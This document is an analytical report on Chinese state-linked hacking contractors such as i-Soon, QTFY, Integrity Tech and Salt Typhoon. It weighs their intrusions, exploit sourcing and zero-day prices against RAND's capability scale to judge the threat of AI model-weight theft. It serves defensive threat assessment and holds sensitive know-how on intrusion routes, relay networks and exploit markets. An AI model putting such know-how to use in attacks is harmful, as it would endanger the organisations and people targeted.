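These prices are poor evidence of skill. A single mailbox could apparently cost more than a ministry's data, so customers seem to have paid at least partly according to how much they wanted the information. SentinelOne reports that i-Soon competed for low-value contracts and that its employees complained about low pay. Competition and low pay would both hold prices down. A low fee may also mean that the target was easy. The prices don't show what i-Soon would have charged for a hard target, or whether it could have breached one.

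### How well had the victims defended themselves?

i-Soon had a remarkable list of victims for a small firm with ordinary tools. SentinelOne says it appears to have compromised at least 14 governments, as well as universities, NATO and pro-democracy groups in Hong Kong. HarfangLab lists the organisations mentioned in the files, including Indian ministries, Thailand's intelligence agency, Nepal's presidential palace and many British government departments. It warns that i-Soon may have invented some breaches and only considered others, but it also thinks that many real victims are missing from the list.

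Outside evidence confirms that i-Soon's campaigns were real. The FBI links the firm to a hacking group that researchers track as Aquatic Panda or RedHotel, according to The Record. Recorded Future also links i-Soon to RedHotel, and to two other groups, RedAlpha and POISON CARP. But i-Soon may not have hacked all of these groups' victims. SentinelOne points out that Chinese hackers share malware and infrastructure so widely that they are difficult to tell apart.

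The indictment is the best source on how i-Soon fared against different kinds of American targets. It does not name the newspaper, religious organisation or university among them.

| Target | Date | Alleged result |
|---|---|---|
| New York newspaper critical of the Communist Party | May 2017 | Copied emails of the chief editor and a vice president after exploiting a flaw in the website |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | October 2017 | Phished more than 100 accounts; failed |
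| Commerce Department and its International Trade Administration | May 2018 | Phished about 63 accounts; failed |
| State research university | February to April 2020 | Accessed at least 21 or so accounts and copied data from several systems |
| New York State Assembly | July 2022 | Tried several mailboxes; got into at least one |
| Large religious organisation | Before 2022, and again in 2022–23 | Broke into an email server and gained access to about 200 addresses |

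Both failures were against federal agencies. Prosecutors attribute the second partly to multi-factor authentication at the International Trade Administration. That is a fairly basic defence, since RAND's SL2 benchmark includes strong logins. But the failures are limited evidence of i-Soon's capability. The man who allegedly carried out the second attack had left the company by then, and two failed phishing campaigns in 2017 and 2018 do not show what it could do five years later.

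Victims outside the United States may have been harder to hack. A foreign ministry or a national telephone company ought to have competent defenders, although many governments run old systems on small budgets. An attacker can also read one official's mail without reaching the ministry's best-protected machines. The telecom cases are more impressive because the leaked files contain call records and lists of mobile base stations. Operators normally keep these in internal systems, so whoever took them had probably got well past an ordinary employee's mailbox.

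Some of i-Soon's most valuable material may reflect the skill of its contacts more than that of its own teams. Prosecutors allege that an unnamed "close associate" of the company, not necessarily an employee, obtained the foreign ministry mailboxes in Taiwan, India and South Korea that i-Soon's chief operating officer sold or tried to sell. The associate had already lost access to the South Korean mailboxes when the chief operating officer offered it in late 2022, and never got it back. In a separate case announced the same day, the Justice Department alleged that another hacker had sold stolen data through i-Soon.

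i-Soon could also choose its victims to some extent. HarfangLab found that it sometimes broke into a network first and looked for a buyer afterwards, or considered keeping dormant access in case a customer turned up. Prosecutors say that contractors in China generally cast a wide net for vulnerable computers and then see what they can sell. A firm that works in this way will build up a long list of victims even if most organisations keep it out. An operation to steal a particular model's weights has only a few possible targets, and if the defences hold, the attacker cannot simply move on to a weaker one.

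### Where i-Soon falls on RAND's scale

i-Soon's headcount and turnover resemble those of an OC4 operation, but its skills do not. RAND's 100 people are all experienced in relevant professions and all work on one target, while i-Soon's staff included salespeople and served dozens of customers. The indictment counts at least 43 MSS and MPS bureaus among the agencies it worked with.

Links to state-sponsored groups do not make the firm OC4 either. RAND describes the category as standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, but says that such titles are only examples and that the written definition takes precedence. That definition includes experience in human intelligence and physical operations. The closest product in i-Soon's catalogue was a Wi-Fi attack device disguised as a power outlet, which someone would have had to plant inside the target's building. Neither HarfangLab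 nor SentinelOne describes an operation that used it.

Most of i-Soon's jobs were probably closer to OC2, which covers attacks with budgets of up to $10,000. i-Soon allegedly charged at least that much for each hacked mailbox, and it had to spend less than it charged to make a profit. Its documented intrusions also relied heavily on deceiving the target's staff, one of the few methods RAND thinks OC2 attackers are good at.

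i-Soon might have mounted something like an OC3 operation if it had put all its best people on one target for several months. It could probably have found the money and perhaps the ten experienced professionals. The operation would still have been weak for OC3, because i-Soon had to get its exploits from others, while the best attackers at that level can often find a zero-day themselves.

Help from customers could have made i-Soon more capable in some operations. According to the indictment, a police officer in Chengdu gave i-Soon the administrator username and password for the New York newspaper's website in May 2017. Nobody has explained how he got them. A contractor with a login like that doesn't have to break in, which is the part of the job it is worst at, so i-Soon's own skill matters less than what its customer will share.

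### From one firm to an industry

i-Soon was probably less capable than the best Chinese contractors. Recorded Future calls it a relatively small entity in an extensive network of private firms. Bernsen writes that it was "not a premier hacking shop" and could not have competed in the Tianfu Cup on its own. Some of its employees hoped to leave for its prime contractor, Qi Anxin. If the better hackers tended to make that move, the most skilled people would end up at firms whose files nobody has leaked.

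i-Soon may be less capable than contractors whose files have not leaked. HarfangLab considers it likely that either a disgruntled insider released the files or an outsider broke in and took them. Companies with happier staff and better security are less likely to have either kind of leak. They may also be better at hacking, though a single leak cannot show whether they are.

The i-Soon files are stronger evidence about the market these firms operate in. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, as saying the files revealed the "scope and scale" of what Chinese industry provides, including running operations and stealing data. The shared malware and second-hand exploits also involve other companies, so they are unlikely to be unique to i-Soon. The leak did not immediately stop the work, since Recorded Future later found new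 domains and servers from RedAlpha and RedHotel.

SentinelOne argues that a contractor's past victims are a poor guide to its future ones, because it attacks whatever its customers order. The absence of AI developers from i-Soon's lists is therefore only mildly reassuring. Other contractors may already have been working on more valuable targets. For example, in HarfangLab's list of British organisations, a note beside the foreign ministry reads "already taken by another contractor".

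## How far have other contractors got through edge devices and telecom carriers?

Some contractors have gone well beyond i-Soon's phishing. US authorities allege that private Chinese firms used zero-days against firewalls, mail servers and national laboratories, and they link other firms to years of spying inside telephone networks. How much each operation matters for a hardened AI developer depends on how the attackers got in, whether they used a zero-day or a known flaw, how long they stayed, how well the victim had defended itself, and what stopped them. Court papers and government advisories usually describe how the attackers got in, but they seldom give much detail about the victim's defences, which matter most here.

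### The Sophos firewalls

Sichuan Silence is a security company in Chengdu. US Treasury officials said its main clients were Chinese intelligence services when they sanctioned it in December 2024. In an indictment unsealed the same day, prosecutors alleged that Guan Tianfeng, a researcher at the firm, and his colleagues had found a previously unknown flaw in firewalls made by the British company Sophos. In April 2020 they allegedly used it to infect about 81,000 firewalls worldwide with malware that collected usernames, passwords and other data.

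According to prosecutors, Sophos discovered the attack and repaired its customers' firewalls in about two days. The attackers then changed their malware so that it would encrypt victims' files if anyone tried to remove it, but that failed too.

Sophos caught the attack so quickly partly because it involved so many firewalls. The attacker used the zero-day on 81,000 devices, and someone could have noticed a problem on any of them. The same flaw might have worked for months against one company's firewall. Sophos reported in 2024 that hackers attacking its products had since moved from noisy mass attacks to quieter ones on selected targets, which is more worrying for an AI developer.

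The case is good evidence that a contractor's staff can break into a fully patched edge device, but poor evidence about the later stages of a theft, because the public allegations concern the firewalls and include little about the networks behind them.

### QTFY's successes and failures

The hackers at Nanjing Xinjiuwei call themselves and their tools QTFY. The fullest account of them is *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). The agencies say the group includes former PLA members, and that the company has done business with two MSS units, one of which had also hired i-Soon.

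The advisory lists 23 dated episodes from May 2018 to June 2026, which the agencies call a sample. Twelve entries identify a specific software flaw or set of flaws, and only one mentions zero-days. Most of the other eleven involved known flaws in products such as VPN gateways and web software. In August 2021, for example, the group attacked a US telecom company through a website flaw that had been public for about two years.

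In eight of the episodes, QTFY scanned a target for weaknesses, tried to get in and failed. The targets included the Energy Department in 2018, a US semiconductor company in February 2024, and the US Senate in March 2026. These failures are weak evidence about the targets' defences, because an automated scan takes almost no effort and the group may have just moved on to another target. Nothing in the advisory suggests a sustained effort against the Senate.

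NASA's case is more useful because investigators know why the attack failed. In August 2019 QTFY tried to exploit a flaw in NASA's Pulse Secure VPN gateway. NASA had already patched the flaw, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*. Pulse Secure had released the fix that April. Regular patching, the ordinary measure that stopped this attack, is part of even RAND's SL1 benchmark.

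Some press reports attribute more break-ins to QTFY than the evidence supports. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) lists the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve and NASA among the agencies whose networks the group "targeted and intruded", but the advisory states only that QTFY used the Pulse Secure exploit against these three. *FBI says Chinese hacking group targeted US government agencies for years* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the court documents do not make clear how successful the group was against several of the agencies.

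QTFY's largest known data theft was in May 2024, when the advisory says it copied data from more than 300 organisations around the world, including US defence contractors, financial institutions and universities. It apparently used a flaw in Check Point's security gateways. Check Point released a fix only at the end of that month, so the hackers either had the exploit before the fix or used it within days afterwards. The flaw let outsiders read files on the gateway itself, so the data stolen from some victims may have been the gateway's settings and password records, not documents from deeper in the network.

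The most serious allegation, made in the advisory, is that in September 2024 QTFY used zero-days in an Ivanti appliance, an edge device through which organisations manage remote computers. The targets were three Energy Department laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another federal health agency and an American maker of security devices. The Pulse of NH quotes the seizure warrant as alleging that the hackers "conducted computer intrusions" at all six. The advisory lists three Ivanti flaws, which fits Bernsen's point about chains of exploits.

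This appliance was probably a weak spot, even though national laboratories sound like hardened targets. In January 2025 CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, and the FBI warned that attackers had been chaining these flaws in version 4.6 of the appliance, which had reached the end of its supported life. Ivanti knew of no such attacks on the newer version, so the laboratories were probably running one that Ivanti was phasing out. A laboratory can also keep its nuclear secrets on a disconnected network while an old appliance protects its office computers.

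The public record does not show how far the hackers got beyond the appliances, what they took or how long they stayed. The subheading of Kapko's report refers to intrusions "undetected for more than eight years", but the report also says the FBI has been investigating the group since at least 2019. QTFY has been active for roughly eight years, so the figure does not show how long the group stayed in any one network.

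The security device maker may matter more to an AI developer than the laboratories do, because an intruder who reached its product code could look for flaws in devices that protect other companies. But the published allegations do not include this.

It is also unclear how much of the hacking QTFY did itself. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the network company Lumen, tracked the operation for a year. Its paper *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes a supplier that provides scanning and hidden routes to several Chinese hacking groups, "rather than conducting direct intrusions". The US agencies, which have access to more evidence, including investigations at the victims, attribute the September 2024 attacks to QTFY's own people. Both could be right if QTFY's staff carried out some intrusions and its customers carried out others. But if a customer carried out the laboratory intrusions,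 those intrusions are better evidence of the state's skill than of the contractor's.

### Scanning and relay networks as a service

QTFY's scanning platform, QScan, helps its users attack sooner after somebody discloses a new flaw. According to the advisory, the group keeps a large database from nearly a decade of internet scanning, so it can look up who runs the affected product instead of starting a new search. QScan also held more than 200 exploits, and it processed over two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. An AI developer's edge devices could easily be in a database like this, which would give the developer less time to install a fix.

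Black Lotus Labs found that QScan swept US military networks broadly and repeatedly, but strict filtering often left it with "minimal feedback". It used quieter probes against selected companies, research bodies and infrastructure operators, and these identified particular software and remote management pages. The military result is encouraging for a developer that exposes very few machines to the internet, but it concerns only the search for a way in. An attacker who fails there can still try phishing or compromising a supplier.

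The other platform, QTRouter, hid where an attack came from. A user connected through a router with modified software, which logged in to a management server. The user could then choose an exit point or chain several together. Exit points included hijacked household devices, addresses at Alibaba's cloud service, and a commercial proxy service called Fastlink. Chinese customers buy such services, known as "airports", to get around the national internet filter. The hackers' traffic could mix with that of ordinary customers, or seem to come from a device near the victim.

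The FBI and its partners found signs that both QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan had used QTRouter. This is some of the clearest evidence that a contractor can support state operations without carrying out the intrusion itself.

A relay network helps someone stealing model weights get around defences that block known hostile addresses or foreign logins, and it slows investigators down. Black Lotus Labs describes the leased lines behind the proxy service as fast and high in capacity, so they could probably carry a terabyte more quickly than a well-protected developer would let it out. But a relay doesn't supply a password, an exploit or a way around a hardware limit on outbound data. It is also much less useful against a developer that requires a hardware security key and an approved device for each login, and never trusts a connection just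 because of where it comes from.

Relay networks can also fail suddenly. QTFY had hard-coded web domains into both platforms for essential tasks, so both stopped working when US authorities seized three domains, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*. One court order could have cut off a months-long theft that relied on this service. The setback might not last, though. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects China to keep using such networks because they are so useful.

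### Integrity Tech and the Taiwanese universities

In September 2024, the FBI took down Integrity Tech's relay network, which researchers call Raptor Train. The network was bigger than anything i-Soon is known to have offered. Allied agencies put its size at more than 260,000 devices, according to SC Media's *Significant Flax Typhoon botnet dismantled*. Hackers had used it to target military, government, defence and telecom organisations in the United States and Taiwan. The hackers tried to stop the takedown but failed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

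The court documents from October 2026 concern two other tools. One of them, Microscan, searched networks for weaknesses that Integrity Tech's clients would later exploit. It has been in use since 2017 and contained more than 1,300 scripts for testing websites and common software. According to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026), Microscan's users scanned a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and gas and electricity companies in Taiwan in 2022. The Tribune notes that the court filings do not establish that anyone breached these organisations.

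Microscan's users scanned two Taiwanese universities in August 2022 and March 2023. Attackers broke into both soon afterwards and installed VPN software so that they could return. The second tool, FishHub, used targeted phishing to install malware that gave Integrity Tech's clients remote access, or that searched for particular files and sent them to the company's servers. The Justice Department says that about 20 Taiwanese universities are confirmed victims.

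None of the published accounts of these intrusions mentions a zero-day. An allied advisory issued with the seizures describes hackers guessing mail server passwords, exploiting website flaws and using free scanning programs. According to iTnews' *ASD joins seven-nation alert as US seizes Chinese hacking firm's tools*, the agencies took the use of free scanners as a sign that the hackers tend to look for more vulnerable targets. The advisory also describes a technique for extracting passwords from the server that manages logins on a Windows network. So at least some of the hackers knew how to gain wider access after a break-in, even if they began with simple methods.

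Universities are probably among the easier targets because they have thousands of users, little control over personal devices and a tradition of open networks. The agencies mostly advise potential victims to take basic steps, such as patching promptly, switching off unused services and requiring a second proof of identity at login. How long the intruders stayed in each university is not public. The FBI's takedown of the relay network did not put the company out of business. FishHub was still running about 18 months later, in March 2026.

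Integrity Tech's customers could also read stolen emails through a private web page. The FBI recovered a database of emails from governments, police, health systems and religious institutions in Southeast Asia. iTnews reports that some of the stolen data was available only to internet addresses in Xiamen, a Chinese coastal city facing Taiwan. As with i-Soon, much of the data known to have been stolen was email.

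### Salt Typhoon's companies and the carriers

The hackers known as Salt Typhoon spent years inside telephone and internet carriers. In August 2025 the United States and its allies published an advisory about the campaign, based on investigations in several countries through that July. CISA (2025) described the hackers' goal as persistent, long-term access to networks.

The advisory, led by NSA, CISA and FBI, links the activity to three Chinese companies: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. The agencies say these companies supply cyber products and services to the MSS and the PLA, but do not say which company took part in which intrusion. The evidence therefore covers the contractors and their customers as a group and cannot show how skilled any one firm is.

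The agencies reported that the hackers had "considerable success" with publicly known flaws, and had not seen them use zero-days at the time of writing. One flaw on the agencies' list, in Cisco network equipment, had been public since 2018. Cisco's investigators reported in February 2025 that the hackers had mostly logged in to its devices with genuine passwords.

Salt Typhoon's ability to stay hidden in networks is more impressive than its methods of entry. Cisco found that the hackers had stayed in one network for more than three years. They changed router settings to keep their access and collected passwords sent over the network. A Homeland Security memo that became public in 2025 described a nine-month compromise of one state's Army National Guard network. Hackers stealing model weights under a tight limit on data transfers would need the same ability to stay hidden for months.

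Hackers can hide much more easily in a carrier's network than in a hardened developer's data centre. Carriers run enormous networks of old and new equipment, and many monitor their routers less closely than their office computers. A White House official said in December 2024 that one administrator account at a victim company had access to more than 100,000 routers. Under RAND's SL3 rules on account access, one stolen login would have given the hackers far less access.

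In November 2024, T-Mobile's security chief said that attackers had tried to enter its network from a connected carrier's network. He said that T-Mobile had detected them and cut the connection, and that they had reached no customers' calls or messages. He couldn't say for certain that Salt Typhoon was responsible. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that a carrier that monitors its connections can stop an intruder early.

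### What carrier access gives a thief

A hacker inside a carrier can learn a lot about people at other organisations. DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* (2025) lists records of who contacted whom, subscribers' details and data from carriers' legal wiretap systems. If the carrier serves an AI developer's staff, an intruder could find out who works closely with whom, when they travel and perhaps which outside suppliers they call. Location records could show who regularly visits a data centre. This information could help a spy choose an employee to deceive, bribe or threaten.

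Carrier access can also expose ordinary phone calls, text messages and unencrypted internet traffic. It usually can't expose the content of calls and messages in end-to-end encrypted apps such as Signal, because only the devices at each end hold the keys. Most websites and corporate connections encrypt their traffic too. An intruder can often still see which services somebody uses, when, and how much data passes.

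Login codes sent by text message are one of the more direct dangers, because someone who can read the message and already has the password may be able to log in as the user. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to stop using such codes. A hardware security key avoids the problem because its secret never travels over the phone network. Employees' personal accounts may be less well protected, though, and attackers can reach an employer through weak security at home. In the second stage of the LastPass breach, the attackers went through an employee's home computer.

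Hackers can also use a carrier to get into its customers' networks. The agencies warned in 2025 that the Salt Typhoon hackers used compromised routers and trusted connections to move between networks. This would be useful against a company that lets its carrier manage its office routers and trusts traffic from them, but much less useful against a developer that encrypts its links and treats the carrier's equipment as hostile.

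None of this gets an attacker into the machines that hold the weights. A developer may send weights between data centres over a carrier's cables, but an eavesdropper would collect only encrypted data, which all but perhaps the strongest states should be unable to read without the keys. Carrier access would help most attackers prepare a theft, but they would still need another way to copy the weights.

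Salt Typhoon also suggests how a contractor could narrow the gap that RAND sees between OC3 and OC4 in eavesdropping and wiretaps. A firm that has spent years inside carriers' networks can pass its access to a state team or use it for another customer, without rebuilding it for each target.

### Silk Typhoon's mail servers and suppliers

Silk Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group it used to call Hafnium. In March 2021 Microsoft disclosed that the group was attacking Exchange, Microsoft's email server software, through four zero-days. The attacks had begun by January. Once inside, the hackers could read mail and install a web shell, a small hidden program that let them return even after the owner patched the server.

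US prosecutors allege that contractors took part. They charged Xu Zewei, who had worked for Shanghai Powerock, and another man, Zhang Yu. According to the indictment, officers of the MSS's Shanghai bureau directed Xu's hacking, first of American universities and scientists doing COVID-19 research in 2020, and later in the Exchange campaign. If China Brief is right about how the MSS divides the world among its bureaus, the Shanghai bureau would also cover American AI developers. Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in July 2025 at the United States' request. His lawyer said they had the wrong man, and the charges remain allegations.

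Prosecutors say that the Exchange campaign targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and succeeded against over 12,700. Like the attack on Sophos firewalls, it used advanced exploits against huge numbers of ordinary victims. The hackers had about two months before Microsoft released fixes. In April 2021 the FBI obtained a court order to remove web shells from hundreds of American servers whose owners had not removed them. Victims that checked their servers carefully could have ended the intrusion sooner, but even they would have struggled to prevent the first break-in.

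The group later made more use of its targets' suppliers. In March 2025 Microsoft reported that the group had been stealing digital keys and passwords from IT companies and using them to reach those companies' customers. The attacker's traffic can then look like routine work by a trusted supplier. This route is especially relevant to AI developers because they rely on many outside providers of software, cloud services and support.

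The best-known case is the theft from the US Treasury in late 2024, which SC Media's *Chinese cyber firm faces US sanctions over Flax Typhoon ties* mentions. The hackers reached the department's sanctions office through BeyondTrust, which makes software for remote technical support. They used a key they had obtained for its support service to get into Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents. BeyondTrust said the intrusion into its own systems began with a zero-day in another company's software. After discovering the misuse, it disabled the key and told the Treasury.

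The Treasury later sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker based in Shanghai, over the breach. Apostol's *12 Chinese Nationals Charged by US Justice Department* reports that Yin and Zhou Shuai were among 12 people charged in March 2025, and describes the two as hackers-for-hire from a group known as APT27. The Treasury says that Zhou ran a company, Shanghai Heiying, and sold stolen data. Private hackers therefore allegedly took part in one of the more skilful operations of recent years, though the published evidence does not show who did which part.

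Of the companies in these cases that a contractor allegedly helped to breach, BeyondTrust is probably the closest to a security-conscious technology company. It sells security software, so it had a strong reason to defend itself, but it still lost a key that gave access to its customers' machines. An AI developer can limit this kind of damage by keeping outside support tools away from the systems that handle weights, which the isolation in RAND's SL4 benchmark would largely do.

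### The cases side by side

The table below compares the main operations. Entries for the way in and the time inside rest largely on allegations by US authorities.

| Operation | Way in | Zero-day or known flaw | Time inside | Victims' defences | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan Silence: Sophos firewalls, 2020 | The firewall itself | Zero-day | Days | Ordinary businesses, with an alert manufacturer | Remote repair by Sophos |
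| QTFY: NASA, 2019 | VPN gateway | Known flaw | Never got in | Had installed the fix | The fix |
| QTFY: more than 300 organisations, May 2024 | Probably Check Point gateways | Very new flaw, perhaps a zero-day | Not public | Mixed | Not public |
| QTFY: three laboratories and others, September 2024 | Ivanti appliance | Zero-days | Not public | Probably an outdated appliance; the rest is unknown | Not public |
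| QTFY: US Senate, March 2026 | Scanned for a weakness | None identified | Never got in | Not public | Scan led to no access |
| Integrity Tech: Taiwanese universities, 2022 onwards | Scanning and phishing | No zero-day reported | Not public | Probably soft | Domain seizures in October 2026, at least for these tools |
| Salt Typhoon: carriers, to 2025 | Routers and stolen passwords | Known flaws | More than three years in one case | Old equipment and overly powerful accounts | Investigations; early detection at T-Mobile |
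| Silk Typhoon: Exchange servers, 2021 | Mail server | Zero-days | About two months before the fixes, longer for some | Mostly ordinary organisations | Microsoft's fixes and the FBI's clean-up |
| Silk Typhoon: US Treasury, 2024 | Supplier's support key | Zero-day, used against the supplier | Not established; up to a few months | Unclassified office computers | Supplier found the misuse and disabled the key |

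No known victim in these cases had defences like those of a hardened AI developer around the systems the hackers reached. The national laboratories, the security device maker and BeyondTrust come closest, since all had good reason to expect skilled attackers. But nobody has shown that the hackers got past anything like several independent layers of security, a restricted interface or a hardware limit on outbound data. The contractors in the better cases could probably get a foothold at many AI companies, particularly through an edge device or a supplier, but no public case shows whether they could get from there to the weights.

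This record is also incomplete. Investigators notice a scan of a whole network, or an exploit that hits thousands of servers, more easily than a single careful intrusion. A victim that discovers one may have good reasons to keep quiet. Several of these firms had operated for years before US authorities named them, so an unknown contractor could have a stronger record than any in the table.

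## Where do contractors get exploits they cannot write themselves?

A contractor that cannot write an exploit can still use one that someone else gives or sells it. i-Soon had almost no exploit developers, but with a good enough exploit from a customer or another company, it could have broken into networks that it could not have breached alone. The networks a contractor can attack therefore depend partly on which exploits others provide and how soon they provide them.

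### From a flaw to a dependable exploit

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) reports that an exploit for a widely used product may take six to eighteen months of full-time work, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. The figures come from interviews with exploit developers and officials, mostly in the United States and allied countries, but Chinese hackers attack many of the same products.

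A researcher usually starts by looking for mistakes in a product's code, which may run to millions of lines. After finding one, the researcher has to work out whether an attacker can do anything useful with it, which versions of the product it affects, and whether an exploit for it works reliably. A failed attempt may leave suspicious traces on the target. Those traces matter little to someone attacking thousands of ordinary firewalls, but they could end an operation against a well-monitored AI company on the first day. Testing reduces this risk, but it takes time, and the manufacturer may fix the flaw before the researcher has finished.

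An attacker often needs a chain of exploits, such as one to run code on a machine and another to gain full control of it. Not every exploit fits into every chain, and patching the flaw behind one exploit can stop the whole chain from working.

Her interviewees estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide consistently produce zero-day exploits. Several companies told her that new graduates need at least a year of training before they can make something worth selling. Chinese firms also seem to depend on a few individuals. A handful of researchers find many of the flaws that Chinese companies report to Western manufacturers, and a company's reports fall when one of them leaves. A contractor could therefore gain or lose much of its ability to write exploits through one or two hires or departures. But for a firm like i-Soon, with perhaps 5 to 15 capable intruders, putting two of them on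 a year-long search that might find nothing would have been a large gamble.

### What exploits cost

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compares several published price lists, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that buys zero-day exploits and sells them to institutional clients. The table shows some of Crowdfense's prices from 2024.

| Target | Price |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the victim | $5–7 million |
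| Android phone, with no action by the victim | $5 million |
| Chrome browser on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, with no action by the victim | $1 million |
| Escape from a virtual machine to the computer that hosts it | $500,000 |
| Apache or Microsoft web server | $500,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange mail server | $250,000 |
| Full control of a Linux machine, starting from limited access | $100,000 |
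| Firewall or gateway from Cisco, Fortinet, Citrix, SonicWall or Sophos | $100,000 |
| Home or small-office router | $50,000 |

At these prices, an iPhone exploit would have cost i-Soon more than half of its claimed revenue for 2021, while a firewall exploit would have cost about 1 percent. An OC3 operation on RAND's scale has a budget of up to $1 million, which is enough for several firewall exploits but not for a phone exploit.

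These are the prices the broker pays, and its customers presumably pay more. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a flaw its finder sells for $100,000 might cost the final customer $750,000 to $1 million, because each middleman adds a mark-up. At that mark-up, an OC3 operation could afford only one firewall exploit. Chinese contractors may pay much less, as DeSombre Bernsen also reports that their government deliberately holds prices down. TrendAI found that edge-device exploits were also far cheaper than phone and computer exploits on an old price list from the Nvwa Project, a Chinese programme that bought flaws.

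TrendAI argues that edge-device exploits are underpriced for the access they provide, so attackers can afford to use one and lose it. The low price may also mean that flaws in these devices are easier to find. Either way, AI developers should expect that even a modest contractor will sometimes get past their firewalls or VPN gateways.

Exploits for the next stages cost more, but not prohibitively so. At Crowdfense's prices, a firewall exploit, a way to take over a Linux machine and an escape from a virtual machine cost $700,000 in total. But these exploits would help only if the developer used those products in the right places, and the attacker would still have to overcome the defences around the weights themselves. TrendAI lists no price for a flaw in confidential computing or in a hardware limit on outbound data.

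### The Tianfu Cup

The best-documented Chinese channel for sharing exploits is the Tianfu Cup, a contest in which teams break into fully updated phones, browsers and other products. It began in 2018, the year the government effectively barred Chinese hackers from competing abroad and required that flaws found in domestic contests go to the MPS. In 2021 its teams made 30 successful attacks on American products, including Windows 10, Chrome and the iPhone's software. According to Bernsen, that was 40 percent more than at Pwn2Own, the main international equivalent.

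i-Soon's two founders discussed in their chats what happened to the winning entries. They said that the MPS obtained the proofs of concept, which are pieces of code that demonstrate a flaw but may not exploit it reliably. The ministry then passed them to the police department of Jiangsu province. The founders asked their contacts where the code had gone next, and learned that the police in Wuxi, a city in Jiangsu, had it. They also said that the ministry shared flaws with Jiangsu and other "strong provinces" every year, though HarfangLab's translation suggests they were partly guessing about who else received them.

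A city police bureau can give a company a "semi-finished" flaw, which the company then tries to turn into a working exploit. i-Soon's chief executive compared this to a "group writing assignment". A larger provincial department may also keep the exploit to itself, ask its cities for a list of targets, break into those targets and give the cities access. A contractor working for one of those cities could then operate inside a target's network without seeing the exploit used to break in.

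Some contractors are closer to the contest than i-Soon was. Bernsen lists Qi Anxin, i-Soon's prime contractor, and Integrity Tech among the contest's organisers. Both companies were well placed to meet the people who wrote the winning code, though this doesn't prove that either received it.

The Tianfu Cup has since become more secretive. It did not take place publicly in 2024, and Recorded Future notes that the Matrix Cup, a rival with $2.75 million in prizes that year, revealed little or nothing about the exploits its teams produced. The Tianfu Cup returned in January 2026 under the MPS and published no results, according to VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy*. Its targets included the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The prize pool was only about $140,000, compared with $1.9 million paid out in 2021. Crowdfense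 offers almost that much for a single firewall exploit, so any team that brought its best work probably had a reason other than the prize.

### Reporting rules and government databases

Since 2021, China has required technology companies operating there, including foreign ones, to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. DeSombre Bernsen says the authorities encourage companies to include proof-of-concept code and instructions for reproducing the flaw. The state may therefore learn how to attack a product before its manufacturer releases a fix.

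The Chinese government has punished at least one company for not reporting a software flaw to it. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a critical flaw in Log4j, a component of many programs, and reported it only to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. Chinese regulators then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba for six months.

Chinese researchers have nevertheless kept reporting flaws to Western manufacturers, supplying 27 percent of those reported to the reward programmes of Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft between 2017 and 2023. American researchers told DeSombre Bernsen that China's security services might tolerate this to keep talented people who want international recognition. But Recorded Future finds that China's main research bodies are making fewer public reports even as the number of such bodies grows, and infers that the state is keeping more flaws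 for itself.

The MSS also runs a national vulnerability database, CNNVD. Researchers and companies that submit flaws to it receive money, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. The database had 15 partner companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. DeSombre Bernsen cites 2017 research that found the database delayed publishing flaws that were useful to MSS operations.

The evidence that contractors receive flaws from these sources is indirect. HarfangLab thinks it "fair to assume" that flaws submitted to CNNVD reach them in the same way as flaws from the Tianfu Cup, but the i-Soon chats it relies on concern only the contest. Flaws reported under the 2021 rules are also less useful to attackers because the manufacturer often knows about them too and may already be working on a fix. Such a flaw might be good enough for a quick break-in, but it is poorly suited to an operation that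 has to keep using it for months.

### Subcontractors, brokers and elite teams

A contractor can also get exploits from other companies, as i-Soon did when it paid NoSugarTech per use for the QQ flaw. Paying per use is cheap for a small buyer, but the seller keeps the flaw and can let others use it. Each additional user makes discovery more likely. The QQ flaw would have been little use against an American AI company because QQ's users are mostly Chinese.

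*Mythical Beasts* (Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold, 2026) distinguishes brokers, who often sell a single exploit, from resellers, who tend to bundle several products with training and technical support. A firm without its own exploit developers would probably need a reseller's fuller service. Buying through either kind of intermediary makes it hard to know where an exploit came from. A manufacturer may already be close to discovering an exploit that the seller presents as exclusive.

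Exploits also come from outside China. The United States put COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit company, on a trade blacklist in 2021, and DeSombre Bernsen thinks this was probably because it sold exploits to the Chinese government. Its founder had said in 2014 that he would have no problem selling to the Chinese government, and that the PLA could always buy through a third party.

The best Chinese teams often belong to large companies. Qi Anxin's Pangu Team is the best-known example, and DeSombre Bernsen says that many large Chinese technology firms have offensive research teams whose work goes directly to the government. A prime contractor could lend such a team to a subcontractor for a particular job, but would have little reason to if it could do the whole job itself and keep the fee.

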